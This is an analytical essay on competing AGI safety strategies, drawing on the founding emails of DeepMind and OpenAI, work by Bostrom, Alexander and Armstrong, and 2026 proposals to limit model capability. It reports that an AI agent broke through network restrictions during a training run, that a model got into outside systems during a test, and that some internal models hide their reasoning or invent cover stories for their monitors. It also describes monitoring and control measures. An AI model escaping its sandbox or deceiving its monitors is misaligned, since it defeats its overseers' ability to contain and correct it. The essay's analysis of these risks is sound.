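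When the email became public in November 2024, Nando de Freitas, a researcher who had reported directly to Hassabis in those years, called most of what the letters said about DeepMind "absolute rubbish". "We were simply scientists," he wrote in a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024). He added that DeepMind had opened its laboratories to Musk and others, and that they had abused its openness. By then de Freitas worked for Microsoft, OpenAI's most important partner, so he had no obvious commercial reason to defend DeepMind, but he had spent more than ten years there and was also defending his own work.

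De Freitas's account of the motives is believable. But Musk's phrase fits the plan whatever the motives, because Hassabis did hope that a single team would build the first AGI. Even well-meaning scientists would hold the kind of power Musk feared if they finished far ahead of everyone else. De Freitas may not disagree. The lesson he drew from the emails was that "The people must decide, and not a bunch of billionaires playing with scientists", and Hassabis's plan for a secluded research centre gave the people no obvious role either.

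### Closed laboratories in 2026

A secluded project is safe only if a powerful AI can do little harm while it stays inside the laboratory. OpenAI had reason to doubt this on 20 September 2026, when an AI agent that should have been working offline during a training run found a gap in the company's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company admitted that its safety case, its argument that the work was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet.

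OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Later that month, the company ended internet access for frontier models during training, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. It had already paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August. That pause followed an incident in which an unreleased model got into outside systems during an internal cyber-security test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

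Keeping a model unreleased stops strangers from misusing it and makes it harder for rivals to copy, but the model could still act on the outside world through a flaw in the laboratory's security. In some ways training is riskier than the period after release, because developers give the model tools and reward it for success before they have finished checking how it behaves.

The pauses give some support to Hassabis's view. OpenAI stopped work on its best models in the middle of a race, which shows that competition doesn't make every pause impossible. But 11 days is much shorter than the six months in Bostrom's example of a safety mechanism. OpenAI was also repairing a fault it had already found, while Hassabis wanted time to look for faults nobody had noticed.

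By November, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing about whether to release their strongest models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release these models, which had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some people wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, while others wanted the companies to stop training new ones.

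An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said the company's responsibility began in training and covered its own use of its models. Anthropic earns its money by releasing models, so it has a motive for saying this, but OpenAI's September incident supports the point. Mills's sources are anonymous and her article contains no test results, so it is hard to tell how bad the problem is or how many employees are worried.

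A company that keeps its best model to itself will still use it, for instance to write code and do AI research. It would have an advantage that nobody else could buy, and outsiders couldn't find the model's faults. Keeping models internal would therefore reduce misuse by the public but concentrate power. Several employees told Mills they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety, so even some people inside the laboratories aren't sure that their leaders meet Hassabis's condition of trust. At least two companies are considering the idea at once, so each would work in secret without the lead that was supposed to make a single secret project safe.

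### Safety as something a machine must be able to do

Legg has come to think that safety and ability are hard to separate. In a short talk, *System Two Safety*, he suggested that the best way to build a safe AGI might be "the obvious thing", and asked the audience to tell him afterwards why this was a terrible idea (Legg, 2023).

Legg set a modest target, an AGI at least as ethical as a competent and highly ethical person, who wouldn't try to turn the world into paperclips. Such a machine needs to reason reliably and to understand the world, including what people value, at least as well as people do. Otherwise, a powerful agent will make mistakes that no competent person would. Its makers also have to tell it clearly which values to follow. Since understanding the world, reasoning, and grasping what an instruction about values means are all abilities, Legg concluded that "A safe system has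 to be a very capable system".

With that in place, the machine would deliberate over each decision, using its knowledge of the world to work out what each option would lead to and choosing the most ethical one. The name comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who called fast, instinctive thinking system one and slow, careful thinking system two. Legg wants an AI to reason its way to an ethical choice instead of relying on trained instinct.

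Legg thought specifying the values would not be very hard, because a model that has learned about people already contains a picture of ordinary human ethics, and its makers only need to point to it. This would have sounded far-fetched in 2011 and is fairly plausible now. But Yudkowsky's old distinction between learning what people value and wanting to act on it still applies. Legg's procedure picks the ethical action only if the machine carries it out sincerely. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or invent a cover story for the people monitoring them. If so, we may learn least from reading the ethical reasoning of the systems Legg has in mind.

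His argument is also about agents that are already powerful. It implies that anyone who builds a powerful agent should make it a good reasoner, but not that making AI more capable makes it safer overall, because a weak system with poor judgement can't do much damage. Legg was optimistic about alignment, and told TIME in 2023 that researchers had a 70 per cent chance of solving it by 2028. He also said the answer might look quite obvious in hindsight, much as Yudkowsky had hoped in 2001.

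DeepMind also plans for other dangers. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), a statement that Legg co-wrote, lists misuse, misalignment, accidents and structural risks. Structural risks are harms that come from the way many people, organisations and AI systems interact. The statement focuses on misuse and misalignment. DeepMind wants to prevent misuse by identifying dangerous abilities, restricting who can use them, and protecting the model's weights from theft, since a thief could bypass its safeguards.

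Misalignment is harder. Their example is an AI that, when asked to book cinema tickets, hacks the booking system to get seats other people have already taken. To train this out, people must be able to tell good answers from bad ones, which becomes difficult once the AI knows more than they do. When DeepMind's program AlphaGo played move 37 in 2016, a move with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used, even expert Go players didn't see how good it was. Dragan and colleagues propose having AI systems help people judge, for instance by debating one another's answers. A separate AI would watch for actions that don't fit the developers' goals. When it was unsure about an action, it would block it or refer it for review.

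None of this depends on DeepMind being ahead. Dragan and colleagues call for international coordination on governing AI, but they describe in much more detail who checks the work inside the company. Legg leads an AGI Safety Council, which analyses the risks and makes recommendations. It works with a second internal council, led by the company's chief operating officer and its head of responsibility, which reviews projects. Everyone they name in those roles works for Google DeepMind.

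## OpenAI in 2015: many AIs in many hands

Hassabis wanted one careful team to build AGI well before anyone else. OpenAI's founders concluded nearly the opposite: AI would be safest if very many people had it, because no single owner could then rule the rest and a malicious user would face many more decent ones. They developed this idea in emails during 2015, and their first version was close to Hassabis's.

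### From a Manhattan Project to a shared technology

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought almost definitely not, and if so, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start "a Manhattan Project for AI" and hire many of the top fifty or so researchers. A non-profit would hold the technology for the world, and the staff would earn start-up-level pay. Musk replied that it was "probably worth a conversation".

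This was still a single-project plan. Only the owner was different.

In an email to Musk a month later, Altman gave the project a mission, "to create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment". He called this "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest", but didn't explain why. He proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it for the good of the world. He, Musk and three others would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious. He also planned to hold back a public letter on regulating AI until the laboratory was under way. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

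So five people were to hold power before it was distributed. If AGI arrived while they held it, everyone else would have to trust those five, much as they would have to trust Hassabis.

The founders were still rewriting their public statement in the week before launch. On 8 December Musk drafted a passage about spreading AI as widely as possible so that its power would not be "overly concentrated". About an hour later Altman sent back a version in which AI should "not be concentrated in the hands of the few". The announcement, which Conn reposted on launch day, kept Musk's idea of AI as an extension of individual human wills but dropped both warnings about concentration. In it, the founders also promised to distribute AI only as widely as was possible "safely", a condition that appears in neither draft.

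The announcement named no rival either, although Altman's first email had been about beating Google. Brockman had told Musk in November that he wanted OpenAI to enter the field as a neutral group and to get people talking about "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". He also thought this was the best way to become a leading research institution. Musk was franker in April 2016, when he told a *New York Times* writer who had asked for his views that the power of AI should be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person", and that this was why they had created OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

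### The quarrel with Larry Page

Musk has often traced OpenAI's founding to an argument with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google and then a close friend. Musk feared that machines would replace humanity. Page thought digital minds might be the next step in evolution, and he called Musk a "speciesist", someone who favours his own species as a racist favours his own race. In interviews in 2023, Musk called the insult "the last straw".

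There is good evidence that the argument happened and that Page used the word. The physicist Max Tegmark, who was there, described it in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, years before Musk sued OpenAI or founded a competitor to it. Tegmark isn't neutral, because Musk had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded. But he treats Page's view with respect and had no obvious reason to invent the exchange. Page doesn't seem to have given his own version in public.

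The date of the quarrel is less certain. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson places it at Musk's birthday party in 2013, while *The New York Times* places it at his 44th birthday party in 2015. Musk turned 44 on 28 June, four days after he had agreed to Altman's plan, so if the newspaper is right, the quarrel may have made him keener on the project but can't have started it. If Isaacson is right, the quarrel came before Google bought DeepMind and would help to explain why Musk tried to buy DeepMind himself. The two men may also have argued about this more than once.

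The founders' published emails from 2015 don't mention Page, and Altman was the first to suggest a laboratory to compete with Google. The quarrel with Page may have influenced the language more. Musk's draft described AI as an extension of human wills, which rules out machines as humanity's successors. Distributing AI widely would not by itself have answered Page, since machines could replace people whether one company or a million people owned them.

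### What the founders said about openness

On 20 November 2015 Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released "any technology that potentially compromises the safety of humanity". The researchers' contracts would refer to the rule. Altman, Musk and Sutskever would sit on the board and elect two outsiders. Musk objected to the link with Y Combinator and to the way staff would be paid, but not to the release rule. OpenAI (2024) published the exchange, mainly to show that Musk had questioned the non-profit structure.

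OpenAI's public statements were more generous. The announcement made promises about publishing and patents without mentioning the board's consent. On the same day, the online magazine *Backchannel* published an interview with Musk and Altman by the journalist Steven Levy, in which Altman said that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. The certificate of incorporation, which the founders filed that month, was more careful, stating that the company would seek to open-source its technology "when applicable".

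Sutskever wrote in January 2016 that OpenAI should become less open as AGI approached, and Musk agreed. By March Brockman had drafted a similar reply to a fact-checker at *Wired*, who had asked whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. Brockman wrote that giving it all away was the best approach in the short term, but that later "it might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". He added that OpenAI would always give away the benefits of its research. Musk approved the reply.

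The founders had therefore never privately agreed to publish everything. In June 2015 Altman expected a continuing discussion about which work to open-source, and Musk had agreed to that. They may have seen little conflict between this and their public promises, because in 2015 they had no dangerous technology to withhold. But the only hint of exceptions in the announcement and the Levy interview was the word "safely". Brockman's draft is better evidence of good faith, since he meant it for a magazine.

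### Why many AIs might restrain a bad one

Levy asked whether giving AI to everyone would also give it to Dr. Evil, the villain of the *Austin Powers* films. Musk said that he and Altman had debated this quite a bit. He thought the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". Altman said that most humans are good and can together contain the bad ones, and he expected that, in the same way, "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors". He thought it would be much worse if Dr. Evil got hold of a single overwhelmingly powerful AI.

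Brockman's answers to *Wired* contain the same argument in a more cautious form. He found it appealing that many agents with "about the same capabilities" could keep any one bad actor in check, but added that he wouldn't claim to have all the answers. The argument has four premises:

1. An AI extends the will of the person who uses it.
2. Most people are decent, or at least don't want a catastrophe.
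3. Many people have AIs of roughly equal strength.
4. Defenders with equally strong AIs can stop an attack before it does permanent harm.

The founders said the first three more or less openly. They left the fourth unsaid, and the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

The second premise is plausible, but decent people would still have to notice an attack and set an AI to work against it, and most people want AI to help with their own jobs and errands. Altman's comparison with human society also leaves out the police. Societies restrain violent people partly by giving some institutions more force than any citizen has, which differs from giving everyone equal strength.

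The third premise depended on what makes an AI strong. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that powerful ideas mattered more than huge clusters of computers. A laboratory can give ideas away. By July 2017 he thought hardware limited what researchers could discover, and he wanted OpenAI to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". Such an advantage might have been necessary for building AGI, but a laboratory that had it would not be one of many equals.

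The argument works fairly well for software. If an attacker uses AI to look for a flaw in a popular web browser, the browser's makers can search the same code with an equally good AI, and they can start before releasing the browser. Once they find the flaw, a single repair protects everyone who installs it. If the attacker finds the flaw first, the victims can often restore their files from backups and fix it. Decent users also help one another, because any of them can report a flaw.

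A new and deadly virus is a much harder case, because the attacker has to succeed only once and the deaths are irreversible. An equally capable AI might design a vaccine quickly, but testing, making and distributing it takes months, and the virus spreads in the meantime. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorise it until that December.

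In such a case, the number of attempts matters more than the numbers of good and bad users. If *n* attackers each make one independent attempt, and each attempt has a probability *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If defenders stop 99 per cent of attacks, that chance is about 10 per cent for ten attackers, 63 per cent for a hundred and nearly 100 per cent for a thousand. Giving AI to more people increases *n*, even if almost all of them are decent. The decent users help only if they can reduce *p*, and for a virus that would take better ventilation and stocks of masks, for example, as well as AI.

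Altman (2026) later made this concession himself in *Our principles*. His example of a danger that no AI laboratory could deal with alone was a new pathogen, and he called for defences that work against any pathogen. He still wanted to put AI "in the hands of as many people as possible", but could imagine periods when OpenAI would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience".

In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, compared the resilience they had in mind to the way societies made cars safe enough for widespread use, with seat belts, crash tests, traffic laws and driving licences. The comparison is a good one, but none of those measures relies on careful drivers outnumbering reckless ones, and licensing bars some people from driving altogether.

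### An AI that obeys nobody

The first premise of the 2015 argument, that an AI extends its user's will, assumes that somebody has solved the control problem. Safety would then depend only on what the user wants. But if Yudkowsky was right that nobody yet knew how to set an AI's goals, distributing AI among a million owners would be no safer than giving it to one.

The argument still has some force if only a few AIs disobey their users. Altman told Levy that one danger of a single dominant AI was that it might go wrong with nothing to counteract it. If most AIs obeyed their users and were about as strong as the rogue, they might contain it just as they would contain Dr. Evil's AI.

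Having many AIs protects against a flawed one only if they don't all fail in the same way. Ten thousand copies of one model share its faults, and models from different laboratories may share some too, since the laboratories train them by similar methods. Hundreds of millions of people can use ChatGPT, but they are not each using a separately designed AI. That might not matter for defence against malicious people, because the users have different aims even when the model is the same, but copies of a model can't protect against a flaw they all share.

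The AIs may not stay equally strong either. If one improved itself very quickly, as in a hard takeoff, it could surpass the others before their users noticed anything wrong.

The argument therefore deals mainly with misuse and concentration of power, and is stronger on concentration. A company can't easily dominate people who have AIs as good as its own, whether or not they could stop a virus. But the "personal AGI" that Altman and Pachocki want to give everyone on Earth wouldn't protect people in this way if OpenAI kept the weights.

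### Musk's curious machine

After Musk left OpenAI, he proposed a different way to make AI safe. According to OpenAI's timeline, he started a competing company, xAI, in March 2023. The next month he told the television host Tucker Carlson that he wanted to build a "maximum truth-seeking" AI that tried to understand the nature of the universe. He thought this might be the best path to safety, because such an AI would be unlikely to wipe out humans, an interesting part of the universe.

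This proposal is about what goals an AI should have, whereas in 2015 Musk had talked to Levy about who should control the technology. It addresses the control problem directly, but the reasoning is weak. Biologists find mice interesting and still dissect them. A machine that was curious about people might keep a few for study, or only detailed records of them, and use the rest of the Earth for telescopes and computers. Bostrom's point that nearly any goal gives a machine reasons to gather resources applies to curiosity too. A truth-seeking AI also might not be honest. Overseers could more easily correct an AI that reported to them honestly, but one that only wanted to find things out could lie to them whenever this helped its research.

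Choosing a goal for a machine also does not ensure that the machine will have it. xAI had said it was aiming for truth, but for some hours in July 2025 its chatbot Grok published posts praising Hitler. The company blamed an update that had led Grok to echo extremist posts by users of X, Musk's social network. The incident does not test Musk's claim about superintelligence, because Grok was nowhere near powerful enough.

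### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

Altman and Brockman kept more of their original view. In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki still wrote that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed". On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman still credited commercial competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power, but they now also wanted limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

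They gave a reason that the 2015 argument did not account for. They wrote, "Even if we succeed in building perfectly aligned AI ..." (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). An AI can hardly be an extension of someone's will if that person can't understand what it is doing. Giving everybody such an AI would not help, because none of its users could understand it either.

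Under the proposal, laboratories would agree on limits that could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. To exceed each limit, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. The first test would be whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future. But Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories respected it, or what would happen to one that didn't.

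Their preferred measure, which Pachocki had proposed a week earlier, is perplexity. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 10 is roughly as unsure as someone choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would be a score that laboratories agreed not to go below.

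Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own record of pretraining loss. But he thought a limit based on loss had three faults. The most basic was that loss does not measure anything a model learns during reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. In that stage, developers reward the model for tasks such as solving science problems and writing working code.

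凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

Kaplan also thought laboratories could cheat with almost no sacrifice, by changing their training to make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a deliberately silly example. A model that can never produce the letter Z assigns zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity is infinite, though it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick but might miss a subtler one.

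His last objection was that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to give models aims their makers didn't intend. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and Kaplan said there was evidence that faulty ones had contributed to some recent incidents. If he is right, a badly chosen limit could make the control problem worse.

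Kaplan works for a competitor, but his main objection isn't partisan. Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses advances made outside pretraining. Larsen and colleagues, who favour slowing AI down, think today's pretrained models might already be good enough for further training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. That AI could then help build smarter AIs despite the limit.

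Kaplan wanted to track three things besides loss: how capable models are after training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. The measure of evasion matters most for the gap in the 2015 argument, because if a model can hide what it is doing, its user can't tell whether it is obeying.

Larsen and colleagues still thought a perplexity limit would do more good than harm, provided that a reasonable third party judged whether companies were keeping to it. They worried that researchers would keep finding better training methods while the limit was in force, and that a company could use all of them at once when the limit ended, or sooner if it broke the limit or was allowed past it. Thieves could also steal the unused methods and pass them to someone who had never agreed to the limit.

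If every leading laboratory kept to a common limit, their models would stay closer in strength, as the founders' 2015 argument required. But a laboratory that had not agreed to the limit could overtake the others while they waited. Altman and Pachocki had written in June that an international organisation should be able to coordinate a slowdown. Faisal notes that Altman and Brockman did not mention government involvement in the November proposal.

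## The January 2016 argument over publishing AI research

On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI became public, Hassabis emailed Musk about interviews in which Musk and Altman had praised open-source AI. He presumed Musk realised that open-sourcing AI was "not some sort of panacea that will somehow magically solve the safety problem". He said there were good arguments that OpenAI's plan was dangerous and might increase the risk to the world, linked to a blog post that made the more obvious ones, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments. Early court copies of the email hid the sender's name, but the unredacted version appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), an issue of a newsletter that reprints documents from lawsuits.

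According to the times in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman six minutes later, and Sutskever answered 48 minutes after that. He fairly summarised the blog post as arguing that if a hard takeoff happens, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything helps someone unscrupulous with a huge amount of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He didn't dispute this. He wrote that as AI got closer, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

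Hassabis ran the laboratory with the biggest lead to lose, and OpenAI had just been competing with him for staff, so he had reasons of his own to want OpenAI to publish less. But Sutskever accepted his argument. The only advantage of openness Sutskever mentioned was that it helped with hiring. He didn't repeat what Musk and Altman had told Levy a few weeks earlier, that many AIs would restrain a bad one. His quick note to colleagues may leave out a good deal of what he thought. Still, Hassabis had asked for counter-arguments, and the archive contains no reply to him. The next email in it, from February, is about DeepMind's chances of building a thinking machine.

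OpenAI (2024) quoted Sutskever's email and the "Yup" to show that Musk knew the mission did not require OpenAI to give away AGI. The emails support this, but the quotation in the main text of the post stops just before the remark about recruitment.

### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog Slate Star Codex had many readers in AI, wrote the blog post, *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015). It begins with an invented history of the atomic bomb. In the 1920s, a group of rich and clever people worry that one country will monopolise the bomb. Their physicists discover a design that uses parts from a Model T engine instead of uranium, but a slight mistake in building it will usually blow up half the world. The group sends instructions to every household. This prevents a monopoly, but everyone is dead within a week.

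The story assumes that mistakes are catastrophic, which is what Alexander had to show. He thought OpenAI's founders assumed the opposite, because they discussed whether companies or Dr. Evil would use AI, which presupposed "that you can use an AI". Alexander wrote that if Dr. Evil could make the first superintelligence do what he wanted, the right response would be to "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because people had no right to expect that much control. Even Google Maps, which excellent engineers had spent years improving, occasionally told people to drive off a cliff. Google could fix the program when that happened, but a machine more powerful than its makers might stop them from fixing it.

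Alexander therefore replaced Dr. Evil with two other characters. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity, and will test hers for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about that and wants to finish first. In a fair race Dr. Amoral wins, because he skips the testing. Alexander had hoped the race would be unfair, because the best researchers would see the danger and join Dr. Good. But if Dr. Good publishes her work as she goes, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on while she is still testing, so the most careless person in the world sets the pace for everyone.

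Sutskever's summary changed this slightly by referring to someone "unscrupulous". Dr. Amoral may have good intentions and think the risk is silly, so a laboratory that looks out only for unscrupulous people would miss him.

Alexander's conclusion depended on how fast AI would improve and how hard it would be to control. He argued in prose, but a table can show the possibilities.

| | Control problem easy | Control problem hard |
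|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff | Many people have obedient AIs of similar strength. Openness helps to stop one owner from dominating the rest. | Faults show up while people can still correct them. Openness gives faulty systems to careless developers, but also to outsiders who can look for the faults. |
| Hard takeoff | Whoever runs the first powerful AI can overpower everybody else. Openness gives Dr. Evil a chance to be that person. | The first powerful AI obeys nobody. Openness lets the least careful developer switch it on. |

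OpenAI's plan works well only if takeoff is slow and control is easy. Alexander said the least about the case where takeoff is slow but control is hard. He seems to have expected that slow progress would make control easier by giving people time to adjust their AIs until the AIs cooperated.

His case for a hard takeoff came mostly from evolution. Getting from cows to hominids with spears took twenty million years, but getting from spears to nuclear weapons took only tens of thousands. On a rough scale of animal intelligence, he put cows at 90, chimpanzees at 99, *Homo erectus* at 99.9 and modern humans at 100, so nearly everything people care about falls within the last tenth of a point. Computers also aren't limited in size by a birth canal, as human brains are. He suggested that once researchers had found a few basic principles, they might get from cow-level to human-level intelligence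 by typing in a bigger number of neurons, and to superintelligence by adding another zero.

He made up the scale, so nobody can use it to predict how quickly a machine would move along it. The guess about size was better, because researchers have since made much of their progress by building larger versions of similar networks. But each tenfold increase in size has meant buying more chips, building data centres and finding the electricity, which takes years.

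Alexander also questioned the founders' fear that a company would use AI to take power. He pointed out that Microsoft's hold on computing had once seemed unbreakable, until Apple and Google outcompeted it, and argued that a government would step in if it saw a company becoming a quarter as powerful as itself. The company could win only if its AI grew too fast for the government to react, but that would be a hard takeoff, in which case openness was a mistake anyway. This is a good reply to the fear of a sudden coup by a company. It doesn't help if the government has the AI, or if a company's influence grows so gradually that there is never an obvious moment to step in. Alexander admitted he would prefer constitutional government to rule by Larry Page, but didn't think the difference belonged on the same scale as human extinction. He was right about how bad the two outcomes are, but gave no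 estimate of how likely either was.

### Openness about what, and when

In 2016 Bostrom released the first version of his paper on openness, which he believed to be the first academic work directly on the question. He thanked all three founders of DeepMind for their comments, but none of OpenAI's founders. His general conclusion was closer to Hassabis's view, but he broke the question up in a way that neither side had.

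He thought more openness in almost any form was good in the short term. Copying software costs almost nothing, so more people would get to use it, although the gain would be small because so much was already public. The effect was harder to predict over a period long enough for new research. If a law forced every company to publish, companies might invest less because they couldn't profit from their ideas. If one charitable laboratory chose to publish, progress would probably speed up a little, which he expected to do more good than harm.

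Whether openness is good in the long term depends partly on whose lives count, so people who agree on the facts about AI could still disagree about publishing. Almost 1 per cent of the people alive die every year, so someone who cares mainly about them has a strong reason to want superintelligence soon, if it could cure diseases and ageing. Someone who gives future generations equal weight should care much more about whether humanity survives. Bostrom thought the effect of openness that mattered most to such a person was that it would make the race to superintelligence closer at the end, when the leader might badly need to pause.

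He also doubted that having many AIs would keep people safe, as OpenAI's founders hoped. Competition among many groups of *Homo sapiens* did not protect the other human species. Openness makes it less likely that a small group will take over, but it also leaves more independent actors who would have to agree on anything. The world may need such an agreement to survive if some future weapon is cheap to make and very hard to defend against. He therefore thought that even the political effects of openness probably increased the risk of extinction on balance.

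Bostrom judged other kinds of openness differently from publishing science and code. Sharing safety methods seemed to him "unambiguously good", as long as it didn't give away too much else. He also welcomed openness about goals, plans and who is in charge, because rivals who expect to gain from a laboratory's success have less reason to cut corners to beat it. He had mixed views on openness about capabilities, meaning what a laboratory's systems can do and what it expects next. It would help society prepare and governments intervene, but it might also make a race worse.

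Bostrom also considered the plan in Sutskever's email, to publish early and close later, though he didn't mention Sutskever. Publishing early would have little downside, because everybody would know those results by the final stage anyway. But a main reason for being open was to assure the world that no small group would keep advanced AI for itself, and a policy that the laboratory can reverse "cannot serve as a credible commitment" to share it. OpenAI therefore couldn't keep the freedom to close while giving a binding promise to stay open. Sutskever also didn't explain in his email how anyone would recognise when to close, and Hassabis had the same difficulty with his grey zone.

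OpenAI later made part of this public. The draft charter that Altman sent Musk in April 2018 said that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. Bostrom had made roughly the same distinction. The following year OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages.

Krakovna thought complete secrecy and complete openness were both really bad, and she wanted to distinguish between parts of the technical work. She considered papers and data fairly safe to share, because neural networks depend on many settings that researchers find by trial and error, and papers seldom give enough detail to rebuild a working system. Releasing all the code for an AGI would be extremely unsafe, since anyone with enough computing power could run it and it might be impossible to stop it from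 copying itself. But a laboratory could publish the code that defines the AI's goal and withhold the code that makes it good at achieving that goal. The public could then check whether the goal reflected society's values.

This attractive idea doesn't fit modern AI very well. Even if a language model's developers published everything they had rewarded it for, readers could still be unsure of the finished model's goals, because it might have learned different ones.

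### What free research is worth to a rich rival

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's first researchers, disagreed with Krakovna about published papers. He had since moved to Tesla to run its AI work. On 31 January 2018 he wrote to Musk that a competitor could re-implement an advance from a published paper "almost immediately". He thought that the basic algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s, that progress came mainly from computing power, data and engineering, and that new ideas were "inert without the scale to also make them scary".

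Google had the scale. DeepMind's operating costs in 2016 were about $250 million, not counting computers, and its parent company made a profit of about $20 billion that year. So if OpenAI couldn't seriously compete but kept publishing, Karpathy wrote, it might be "making things worse" and helping Google "for free". Musk forwarded this to Sutskever and Brockman a few hours later and said Karpathy was exactly right.

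Krakovna and Karpathy may both have been right, but about different readers. A student with one computer may struggle for months to reproduce a result that a well-staffed laboratory can copy in a week. That would be a problem for the 2015 plan, because published research would most help those who already have the most power. The objection also applies when takeoff is slow and control is easy, the one case in which Alexander thought openness made sense.

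Karpathy, however, was arguing for a proposal that sounded better the weaker OpenAI's position looked. He wanted OpenAI to attach itself to Tesla, his employer, and use Tesla's profits to pay for computers.

Later events supported his reasoning, but with the companies' roles reversed. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, a new design for neural networks. OpenAI built its GPT models on it, found the money to make them very large, and overtook Google. Free research did help whoever was prepared to pay for scale, but that wasn't the richest company. Publishing also didn't spread power widely, since only a few organisations could afford to train such models.

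### The mathematics of a close race

Three Oxford researchers had already built a simple mathematical model of a race like the one between Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

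Suppose a careful team has a capability of 0.6 and a safety level of 0.5, while its rival has a capability of 0.5 and a safety level of 0.3. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so the careful team scores 0.1 and the rival scores 0.2. The rival wins despite being less capable and less careful, and the chance of disaster is 0.7, compared with 0.5 if the careful team had won.

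Those safety levels wouldn't last if the teams could see each other. The careful team could win by dropping its safety level just below 0.4, which would reduce the danger to slightly over 0.6. But the rival would then cut its own precautions further, and the teams would keep undercutting each other. Where they stop depends on what the paper calls enmity, *e*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. If *e* is 0, it doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

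If the leader is ahead in capability by Δ and chooses safety level *s*, the other team can win only with a safety level of *s* − Δ or lower, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The trailing team stops cutting safety when these values are equal, which gives *s* = Δ/*e*. In the example Δ is 0.1, so with an enmity of 1 the leader's safety level is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90 per cent. With an enmity of 0.5, the chance is 80 per cent. If *e* is no bigger than Δ, the leader takes every precaution. In this model, Hassabis's plan to stay far ahead makes good sense, and so does anything that makes rivals mind less about losing.

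Armstrong and colleagues also asked what happens if teams know less. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and µ, so a large µ means skill matters a lot compared with cutting corners. Then they found the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

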